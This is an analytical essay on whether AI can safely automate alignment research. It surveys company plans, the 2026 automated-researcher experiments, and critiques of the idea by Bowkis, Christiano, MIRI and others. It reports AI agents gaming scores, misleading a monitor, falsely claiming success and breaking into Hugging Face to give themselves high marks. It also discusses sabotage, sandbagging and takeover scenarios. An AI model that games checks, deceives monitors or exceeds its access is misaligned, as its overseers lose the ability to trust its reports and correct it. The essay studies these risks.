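OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic. A 2024 news report by Kahn, listed in Gwern Branwen's *'AI safety' tag*, has a headline saying that OpenAI never delivered the promised computing power, according to unnamed sources. This is a reason to doubt that a company will keep funding the plan when other projects need the same computers, but it isn't evidence that the plan can't work.

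OpenAI still plans to use AI to help align AI. Pachocki says its first of three priorities is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself. He expects this to help partly because earlier advances in alignment, such as training on human feedback, came out of general progress in AI. The LessWrong commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* concludes that he is ultimately counting on automated alignment researchers. That fairly describes his technical hopes, but he also asks for voluntary slowdowns, compulsory safety standards and international coordination, which suggests he is not sure the plan will work.

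Anthropic is more tentative, saying in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that it "might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors" once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people. A 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues sets out Google DeepMind's overall approach to safety, which relies partly on AI systems helping people judge the work of other AI systems.

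### The case for handing over the research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest defence of the plan in an essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He argues that time is short because making superintelligence safe may take an enormous amount of difficult research, and people are few and work slowly. If AI systems do most of the work of making AI more capable while people do all the work of making it safe, safety research will fall behind. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he grants that a little human labour might be enough to solve the problem, but he doesn't want to rely on that.

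His next argument compares two ways to align a superintelligence. People could work out how to do it by themselves, or they could first align an AI at the level of a top human researcher and then use its help. A superintelligence could itself do alignment research, so aligning something weaker can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence. Anyone who could succeed without AI help could therefore also succeed with it, and the assisted route might work even where the unaided one is too hard.

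This is a good argument about what is possible, but it doesn't cover a company that wrongly believes its AI researcher is aligned. Carlsmith recognises that many people who object to automated alignment research think humans must solve more of the problem before the first handover than the plan's supporters intend, rather than insisting on human labour for its own sake.

The AI need not be superhuman at the start, which makes its work easier to check. Human experts already judge research at their own level whenever they read a colleague's paper. Judging an AI's research is harder, because experts usually know that a colleague is trying to do good research and not merely to please them. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work is good. Carlsmith still thinks an AI at the level of a top expert is substantially easier to judge than a superintelligence. People could still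 supervise such an AI by letting the research run and intervening only when they saw a problem.

Carlsmith recommends starting with research that experiments can test. If the aim is to make a model cheat less often, people can count how often it cheats. Most experimental science needs more judgement because somebody has to interpret the results, but a further experiment can often settle a dispute. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and they never see the answer. His examples include overall strategies, new accounts of what agency is, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), and Google DeepMind's 2025 paper.

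Experimental research could then help people judge conceptual research. Automated researchers might plant a hidden aim in a model and compare methods of finding it, or run thousands of debates to learn when debate helps a judge. People would use the methods that survived such tests to check work they can't test directly. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy AI researcher won't require major untestable conceptual advances, though he assumes that building a safe superintelligence will. By that stage, people would be handing over much more, because AI systems would be helping with strategy as well as experiments.

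Commercial incentives may help too. An AI that flatters its users or cheats on its tests is bad at drug research and programming, so companies will try to fix these faults whether or not they care about superintelligence. But the fixes could come too late, after AI systems have begun to improve one another quickly. Carlsmith would prefer not to use AIs that might be scheming. If there were no other plan, he would use them temporarily, and only for work that people could check very thoroughly, though he says the idea "should scare us".

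He thinks the alternatives are no more comforting. People could try to agree on a long worldwide pause, or use AI to develop computer emulations of human brains and have the emulations do the research. He concludes that people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but that they could plausibly fail at several points.

Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, has a more demanding goal. He asks what it would take to trust an AI enough to replace human researchers altogether. To show how trust could pass from one AI to the next, he imagines an AI that faithfully imitates a top researcher doing three months' work. Many copies working together might manage what that researcher could do in six months, and could then create and check an AI that imitates six months of work. Twelve such doublings would lead from three months to more than a thousand years. Clymer's point is that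 each AI differs only a little from the one that checked it, and training is most likely to fail when the situation changes a lot. He doesn't expect companies to follow this recipe.

Small errors could still add up. If each of the twelve handovers had a 95% chance of preserving alignment, and nobody corrected any failures, all twelve would succeed only 54% of the time. Clymer replies that aligned researchers would look for faults in their successors and repair them. People's main job would then be to make sure that the earliest AI researchers aren't just pretending to be aligned. His critics doubt that people could tell whether they had removed the pretence or taught the AI to hide it better.

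### A problem with a score

By 2026 researchers could test parts of the plan. In March Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak in other models with little human help. (A jailbreak is a disguised request that gets a model to do something it should refuse.)

A more ambitious experiment followed in April. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a problem that the Superalignment team had studied, and two of that team's co-authors, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, took part. The problem is how a weak AI can train a stronger one. The weak teacher stands for people, and the strong student stands for a future AI that knows more than they do. A student that simply copied its teacher would also copy the teacher's mistakes. The agents had to find training methods that let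 the student do better than that, and the score was

performance gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) / (student's best possible result − teacher's result).

For example, if the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student could reach 80% with perfect teaching, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 0.97. The agents had far more working time, about 800 hours in total, but each hour cost only $22.

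The best method also worked on mathematics, where it recovered 0.94, and on programming, where it recovered 0.47. The second-best method helped with mathematics but made programming worse. When researchers tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic sells, they found no statistically significant improvement. They tested only one idea and scored it in a simple way, so this is not strong evidence that the approach fails on large models. Anthropic warns that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

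Some agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another was supposed to have a model predict whether programs worked, but realised it could run the programs and read off the result instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

The agents did best when people gave each one a different, vague starting point, and worse when people prescribed every stage of the work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the real question is when machines will be able to propose good research directions themselves, because that was the only meaningful role left to people. He leaves out that people also chose a problem with a clear score, designed the test, and discarded results obtained by cheating.

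### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

In August the same research programme tested automated researchers on ten faults that AI companies have to deal with (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Drops a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Grants a harmful request that somebody has disguised |
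| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is reading |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
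| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success and ignores what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small model that showed it. They worked in a loop for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results.
2. It proposes a training method and writes a short paper explaining it, before it has any results to explain away.
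3. A separate AI monitor reads the code. It rejects any method that uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

The score on each test was the share of the distance to perfection that the method covered:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

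A model that improved from 0.40 to 0.85 would have closed 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five such tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which penalizes uneven progress. If a method closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average would be 63%, but the geometric mean would be only 43%. If it made no progress on one test, its score would be zero.

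The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a test hidden from the agents. But some of these hidden tests were quite similar to the visible ones. For power seeking, the hidden test used new games from a collection that the agents were already trying to do well on.

Chen and colleagues also ran the methods on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They then tested the improved models with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents awkward situations for another and a judge AI scores the second one's behavior. The improved models did better than the originals on almost every type of failure and conversation length. When agents worked on only one test instead of several, their improvements did not carry over to other tests.

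For comparison, the team recruited 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a method, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

This comparison heavily favours the agents. They could see how each attempt had scored and try again, and their result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The people got one attempt each and couldn't correct it. A promising idea that failed to improve one test scored zero. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But the human figure is an average over six people, and Claude's best method did only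 20% better than the best human proposal. Both of those methods centred on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that AI could find promising methods for people to refine, at about $4 an hour against the $150 they paid the human researchers.

Another part of the study bears on Clark's question. The researchers started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. So on these problems the agents didn't need a person to tell them where to begin. But they relied heavily on published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one known technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents were good at refining ideas, but the runs rarely tested whether they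 could replace a mistaken one.

### Side effects and cheating

Safety training can also make a model less useful, so the researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed its performance on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Anthropic's summary says that the fixes didn't degrade capabilities. The full paper is more cautious, noting that the check used so few questions that it could miss a fall of up to roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these falls could be chance. If the cases were independent, the probability of all ten falling by chance would be about one in a thousand, the same as ten coin tosses all landing heads. They aren't fully independent, because all ten used the same questions, but a real loss seems more likely than chance.

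The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and excluded those attempts, so none of the cheats became a method that the study reported. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. One described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases an agent made training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor about what it was doing. Some attempts did more than one of these.

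Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and monitored it for cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal its bad intentions in its written reasoning. Pachocki reports that this kind of evidence is getting weaker at OpenAI. The 2.4% figure therefore covers only the cheating that the monitor found, and it might have been lower if the model had hidden its cheating more carefully.

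The researchers softened some of their claims after first publishing the study. They originally titled it *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and wrote that the methods preserved general capability. In the revised paper, they removed "reliably" from the title, described the failures as "well-characterized", and wrote that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

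In most of the study a strong AI improved much weaker ones, which is the reverse of what the plan requires. So the researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training examples but couldn't invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of examples. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

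Of these studies, this one came closest to trying out a step of the plan, and the result is impressive. But the step was small, because Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The early version had also received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 spent its 60 hours trying to raise the same kind of Petri score that the researchers then reported, whereas Anthropic's own training has to prevent many faults besides these ten. A fairer test would compare the two versions on problems that neither Sonnet 5 nor Petri had covered.

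### Failures without a score

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that public tests or automated audits can measure. There is now good evidence that AI can do useful alignment research on these failures. The researchers didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, which Pachocki expects to weaken good behaviour.

They also didn't test scheming. The small models in the main study had between two and seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and are far less capable than the systems people worry about. The deception tests check whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says at other times. A capable schemer could pass them all by telling the truth until a lie was worth the risk. Bowkis and colleagues think automated research is most dangerous on hard-to-supervise problems like scheming.

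The tests can also miss rare failures, as can spot checks on an oracle's answers. They had about 200 examples each on average, so they would almost certainly miss something terrible that a model does once in 10,000 conversations. In a service with a million conversations a day, it would happen about a hundred times daily. Chen and colleagues propose training an AI on the history of earlier failures to predict which new ones are likely to appear in the next model. This might help with faults that develop gradually, but there would be no such history for a fault that no earlier model was capable of.

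Even measurable failures may become slow to study. The agents could try about 150 methods because each took only half an hour to train, or roughly three days of computing in total. If a failure appeared only after an AI had worked on its own for three days, the same number of trials would take well over a year on one machine. Companies could run trials in parallel, at a much higher cost. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Carlsmith wants companies to restrain capability growth even if automated alignment research succeeds, because the automated researchers will need time to do the work.

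## How could AI's answer to alignment mislead its builders?

An AI could give its builders a wrong answer about alignment without scheming. Even if it did the research as well as its training allows and people reviewed the work carefully, everyone involved could still conclude that a dangerous model is safe. In a May 2026 paper written at Britain's AI Security Institute, Bowkis and colleagues argue that the companies' plan to have each AI help align the next could fail in this way.

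Bowkis and colleagues worry that a company could fail to align its next model but believe it had succeeded. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail, which are that an AI sabotages the research or that nobody finds a way to align the model. A company that found no solution would at least know it, and could keep the model switched off.

### What a company has to know before it releases a model

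Research on aligning a new model has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate based on all the evidence of how likely the model is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues take "safe" to mean that the model isn't scheming. The assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement.

A safety assessment of a new model has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If calibrated assessors gave each of a hundred models a 1% chance of scheming, about one of them would be scheming. A calibrated estimate of 30% would be bad news, but the company would know not to release the model. An estimate of 0.1% that should have been 30% could lead the company to release a schemer. If the new model will help align its successor, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that work, so one bad assessment could make later ones unreliable.

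The next premise is that an assessment depends on judgements that are hard to supervise. A company can't put a powerful AI in a position to cause a disaster and count how often it does, so researchers have to measure something else, such as its answers to honesty tests, patterns of activity inside it, or the behaviour of a weaker model they have deliberately given a fault. Then somebody has to judge what those results imply about the AI itself. Making a model better at programming is easier, because researchers can measure almost exactly what they care about.

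At first, people would make most of the major judgements. But even an agent that only runs tests decides which bad behaviours to look for, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and how to present the results. Later, agents would propose the research directions and write more of the assessment, while people would review the results much as a funding body reviews the work it has funded.

### Ten reassuring studies

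Somebody also has to combine the evidence, and this can go wrong even when every study is sound. Suppose a company starts with even odds that its new model is scheming, then runs ten studies, all of which are reassuring. Each study was certain to be reassuring if the model is safe, and had a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is scheming.

If the studies are independent, a scheming model had a chance of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, of passing them all. A safe model was certain to pass. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model is scheming is now

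(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) = 1/1,025,

or about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, in which case all ten would be reassuring whatever the model was like. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on one theory of why AI agents behave as they do. A scheming model's chance of passing becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.201,

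and the probability that the model is scheming is 0.201/1.201, or about 17%.

| Reassuring studies | Probability of scheming if the studies are independent | Probability of scheming with a 20% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

Because the studies share an assumption, the company learns almost nothing after the fifth one, and a thousand more of the same kind would still leave the probability of scheming near 17%. Researchers would do better to test the assumption. If they cut the chance that it is false from 20% to 2%, the original ten studies would bring the probability of scheming down to about 2%. The unbroken run of good results is also a reason for some suspicion, because such a run is more likely if the assumption is false. In this example, the run raises the chance that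 the assumption is false from 20% to 33%.

These numbers are invented, and a real company may have no good way to estimate the 20%. A dependence that appears only when many papers are taken together is harder to notice than two papers using the same technique. Dependence can also arise suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, all the studies that ruled this out fail at once. A company could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers so that people had less to combine, but it would then be trusting the agent's choice. Safety engineers in other fields draw diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think this could help with the dependencies people know about.

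### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers share assumptions too, as physicists did when they believed in the aether. Bowkis and colleagues therefore also need to show that reviewers would miss more mistakes in research by AI than in research by humans. They give five reasons to expect this.

- **Training on approval.** Training rewards work that reviewers accept, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice.
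- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might call a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. Anyone who saw the name could fix it in seconds, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for a reviewer to look for.
- **Shared origins.** Copies of a model have the same training and the same internal numbers, so they are likely to share mistakes.
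- **Volume.** Agents can produce far more papers than people can, which leaves reviewers with less time for each and more connections to miss.
- **Arguments people can't follow.** A method for aligning a superintelligence might depend on concepts that no person understands.

The last reason may soon apply to much of AI development. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, predicted in October 2026 that large parts of AI development would become extremely hard for people to follow. People would then have to rely on AI to review other AI, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

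Mistakes would spread further if agents also designed the measures of success. In the experiment where Claude worked on weak teachers and strong students, people chose the score. If an agent had designed a flawed one, the flaw would have affected every later method meant to score well.

Current models already misreport their work under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success on impossible coding tasks 29% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on such tasks 45% of the time by default. These figures measure different things, so they don't show which model is more honest. They are good evidence that models will cheat or misreport when they can't succeed, but weaker evidence that reviewers would miss it, since reviewers can run the code.

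In alignment research, a task may be impossible without anyone knowing. For example, an agent asked to prove that a model is safe might be unable to do so because the model isn't safe. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside its intended task but continued, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes this from an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

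Some of the five disadvantages may be smaller than they look. Agents can review papers as well as write them, and a model from another company might notice a mistake that seems strange to a person. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than comparable human research. They propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide mistakes in a set of papers and another team looks for them with an agent's help. The experiment would show whether AI reviewers make up for the extra volume.

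### Why trial and error may not correct them

Physicists gave up the aether after later experiments, but a company that wrongly judges a powerful AI to be safe might not get a chance to correct its mistake. For now, researchers can test their methods on models that are weaker than people and that often write down what they intend or deceive clumsily. A method that works on those models may fail on one that can deceive its testers without being caught.

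This premise is too strong if it means alignment researchers get no real-world feedback. The Hugging Face attack was a serious failure, but OpenAI regained control, outsiders investigated, and other companies could learn from it. Accidents like that can correct many false beliefs about careless or reckless systems. They are much less likely to reveal a scheming AI, which would have reason to avoid small failures until it could get away with a large one.

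### Two incomplete remedies

People could try to train agents to make the difficult judgements well the first time. Rewarding the judgements people approve of won't achieve this, because people's approval is unreliable on these questions. Bowkis and colleagues consider two other methods and find problems with both.

One approach is to train an agent on a related task that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better test. Predicting those results might teach it a lot about what makes models honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict bad measurements.

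Good writing is hard to define, but people recognise it fairly well, so AI companies can train for it directly. Their success with writing therefore doesn't settle whether a skill carries over to a task people judge badly. To find that out, someone must either be able to judge the task well or have the kind of theory Pachocki wants, which would predict what carries over.

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which could break a large judgement into smaller ones. One of these might be how much people can learn about a new model from an experiment on a deliberately faulty one, and experts could disagree about that too. Breaking up the work would still help if the small judgements were easier than the large one, but nobody knows how often they are. People would also have to combine the answers, and debate and similar methods don't yet deal with answers that depend on one another.

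Researchers can at least test these methods on questions with known answers. They could check whether a method helps non-experts judge work that experts can already judge, or test it on research finished after the model's training data ends. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative studies. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the original conclusions. People would have less to check, but if all ten papers in the earlier example shared a false assumption, the new studies might well share it too.

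Irving, one of the four authors, said in a podcast interview with Reed (2026) that the companies' plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

### Would human researchers do any better?

Human researchers would also have to rely on indirect measurements, combine evidence that might share a false assumption, and decide whether to release a powerful AI without a safe way to test it first. Without AI, they would do less research and avoid the strangest mistakes, but a small community that reads the same papers can share assumptions as thoroughly as copies of a model.

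Großmann raises an objection that applies whoever does the research. He points to mathematical results showing that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently powerful program, whether it will behave as required in every situation. A finite number of tests can't settle this for an unlimited range of situations either.

Großmann accepts that these results don't show that every AI is impossible to verify. No program can check every other program, yet some of the tools that checked the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one. Their designers made them to be checkable and could state exactly what the tools had to do. Developers train large AI systems instead of writing out their rules, and nobody can state "never deceive people" with the same precision. So a company would probably have to settle for an estimate of how safe its AI is, whether people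 or machines did the work.

### Models that want high scores

The argument so far assumes that the AI doing the research isn't scheming. Christiano's Hinton Lectures, which began in Toronto on 9 November 2026, give reasons to worry about what it wants. Developers give a model tasks and reinforce whatever earned a high score. According to Wiblin, who published the lectures, Christiano thinks this produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the models sometimes leads them to cheat more cleverly rather than stop.

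Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks and its graders catch 60 cases. If they punish those 60, they still reward the other 40. The model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to favor the methods the graders missed. The graders would catch fewer cases either way, so they couldn't tell from the drop which lesson the model had learned.

Developers have known about score-seeking since at least 2016, when OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described how an agent could put collecting reward above other measures of success. The agents of 2026 have far more ways to seek high scores. In Christiano's account of the Hugging Face attack, reported by El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), agents found that cheating was the quickest way to complete their tasks, but realised that evaluators would penalise any cheating they noticed. The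 agents broke into Hugging Face to learn more about how they were being scored. In less than a week, they also controlled parts of OpenAI's internal system and were giving themselves high marks.

Christiano suggests that if the systems of 2028 failed in the same way, they might see people as the main obstacle to high scores and try to keep them distracted or misinformed. He thinks that could grow into an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and people cannot stop them. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance at roughly even, though he says any figure is a subjective opinion.

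The attack is strong evidence that agents will go to great lengths for a score, but weaker evidence that they would try to take over. Wiblin notes that the agents lacked the ambition to take over and didn't treat people as obstacles. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) lists several ways such an incident could end less badly. For example, the agents might stop caring once they had their reward, or people might notice while they could still undo the damage.

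However, score-seeking could ruin alignment research even without a takeover. A model that seeks high scores will seek them for its alignment research too. Where reviewers can't recognise the right answer, it has a reason to write whatever will convince them. Bowkis and colleagues don't count isolated cheating as scheming, but a model that covertly planned all its research around its scores would meet their definition.

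Researchers are working on ways to stop this. In November the company Goodfire announced a training method that uses signals inside a model to reward it for reaching an answer in the right way. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics puzzles and had access to a file of answers that Goodfire had told them not to open. With ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says its method sharply reduces the tendency to cheat, but has tried it only on models about one three-hundredth the size of the leading ones. A larger model might also learn to hide the signal.

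Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. He expects better grading to help with the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will find the solution while they rapidly improve one another. His research centre is working on a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely.

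### An AI that could solve alignment may already be dangerous

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has long doubted that people could safely use AI to solve alignment. To work out how a superintelligence might deceive people, an AI would have to understand deception, human judgement and the training of minds like its own. It could use the same knowledge to deceive its builders. They would therefore need to trust it before it could help them, which is the same circular problem as in Good's hope for a docile machine. MIRI wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved alignment.

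The best reply to MIRI's objection is that many jobs in alignment research don't need a superintelligence. The agents that reduced sycophancy and other measurable faults in small models did useful work without being able to overpower anybody. Many copies of an AI as capable as a good researcher could do much more, while people limited what each copy could access. The objection is stronger for the conceptual work that may remain, because it can't all be done through checkable experiments and the AI may need unusually good insight into minds.

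An AI can be dangerous without being too powerful to contain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could break into a company but not take over a country, and OpenAI stopped them. The plan needs an AI that can do the hardest alignment research before it becomes too powerful to contain, and nobody knows whether the research ability will come first. This objection doesn't apply to human researchers, because solving alignment wouldn't enable them to overpower everyone else.

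### A scheming AI could sabotage the work

A scheming AI would have a motive to do alignment research badly, since good research might expose its hidden aim. It could do honest work most of the time and poor work only where it mattered. It would choose errors that cause harm, whereas an honest AI's mistakes might sometimes be harmless.

Builders might also find it hard to tell whether an AI is unwilling or unable to do the work. In November, Zvi's *AI #194* listed among the week's news that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A model can be bad at a job for many ordinary reasons, so this isn't evidence of sabotage, but a company that depended on an AI to do its research would need to know the reason.

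People can reply that sabotage is risky for the saboteur. Suppose reviewers have a 5% chance of catching any one sabotaged result. If the AI needs to sabotage fifty results, and the chances are independent, they have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of catching it at least once. Catching it would give them strong evidence of scheming, which an overall safety assessment badly needs. They could also have differently trained models check the work, and use an AI they distrust only where they can verify what it does. This is a good defence when a saboteur has to cheat often, but if one false conclusion is enough, reviewers still have only a 5% chance of catching it.

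Human researchers can also sabotage their work, and a few might have a reason to. But hundreds of copies of a scheming model would probably share the same secret aim, which is unlikely among hundreds of people. The risk of sabotage is therefore a much stronger objection to relying on AI researchers than on human ones.

### Competition may leave too little time

These checks take time, and a company that spends an extra six months on them may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Christiano sees data consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the past six to twelve months. According to Zvi, Christiano thinks ten years of progress could happen in one. AI would then advance as much during a three-month investigation of a new model as it would have in two and a half years at the old pace.

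Estimates of when superintelligence will arrive vary widely and change quickly. In June, Irving expected it in roughly two to three years. Christiano now gives about a one in three chance that it will arrive within a year if companies don't slow down. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By mid-November he thought the risk was closer to 10% than to 1%. AI's progress in mathematics had impressed him, as had what METR learned about the pace of research at Anthropic. Three METR researchers had spent weeks there examining private data but could not publish the results, so outsiders can't check this part of his evidence.

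Carlsmith's point that safety research without AI would fall behind is a good reply, because competition would be at least as serious a problem for human research as for research that uses AI. But faster agents can't shorten every experiment or give people more time to understand the results.

Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now. He wants them to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, a company that paused because its model seemed dangerous might have the model stolen. A rival would then have the same system and perhaps less interest in making it safe, so the company would find it much harder to stay paused while its researchers, human or AI, finished their work.

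## Should AI settle questions of strategy, ethics and philosophy?

Even if researchers learned to make AI pursue any aim people gave it, someone would still have to choose the aim. An obedient superintelligence could carry out a plan for sharing the world's wealth, but people disagree about what a fair share is, and earlier generations were confident in moral views that now look appalling. Some researchers therefore want AI to help decide which aims are worth pursuing, or to make that decision itself.

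### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which gives the example of Fred, a man who wants a diamond. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts.

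Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everybody at once. A superintelligence would study people's minds and predict what they would want under better conditions:

1. They know more. Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
2. They think faster and better, so they notice simpler ways to get what they want.
3. They are closer to the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the AI gives weight to the hope.
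4. They have grown up further together, since people change their minds by arguing with one another.
5. The AI acts where the predicted wishes agree and leaves matters open where they don't.

Yudkowsky's proposal weighs wishes by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people hold them, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60%. He also wanted the AI to be more willing to forbid than to command when a prediction went far beyond what people can now understand. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody today could follow, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI should stop rather than guess.

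Two days after drafting these rules, he decided that some of them belonged to a later stage. The AI would first have to find out what arrangement humanity would choose, which might be a legislature, a different AI or no AI at all.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons for preferring this to a list of values. Any list would leave out some of people's hundreds of drives, and an AI given ten rules would sacrifice everything else to them, for example by keeping people safe at the cost of their freedom. A list would also lock in the morality of its day, and he pointed out that many people still remembered when black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus. Finally, the programmers are ordinary people, with no right to a larger vote than anyone else.

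LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives two main problems with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV): it would be extremely hard to implement, and human values may not converge. The second problem would remain even with perfect technology, since a devout Catholic and a committed atheist might each become wiser and disagree more. Carlsmith has raised a related difficulty about idealised values in general. A person could become wiser along many paths that lead to different selves, and something has to determine which path is taken. The programmers would partly determine this when they defined "wiser", so CEV would reduce their influence without removing it, as Yudkowsky admits.

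### Leaving the hard thinking to the AI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats CEV as one case of a broader strategy he calls indirect normativity. Instead of specifying values, people specify a process for the AI to work out what is valuable. *Superintelligence 14*, another part of Katja Grace's reader's guide, describes this as outsourcing the hard intellectual work to the AI. Bostrom's reason is that people may not know what they truly want or what is good for them.

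He also considers telling the AI to do what is morally right. The AI would then follow the moral truth, if there is one, even where it conflicts with humanity's extrapolated volition. But morality might require sacrifices that nearly everyone would hate. In a gentler version, the AI rules out whatever is morally forbidden, then chooses among the remaining options according to humanity's extrapolated volition.

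The encyclopedia entry *Principle of epistemic deference* sets out the assumption behind Bostrom's approach, which is that people should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true than theirs. This is plausible, but people would be deferring to what the AI told them, which could be false even if its beliefs were accurate.

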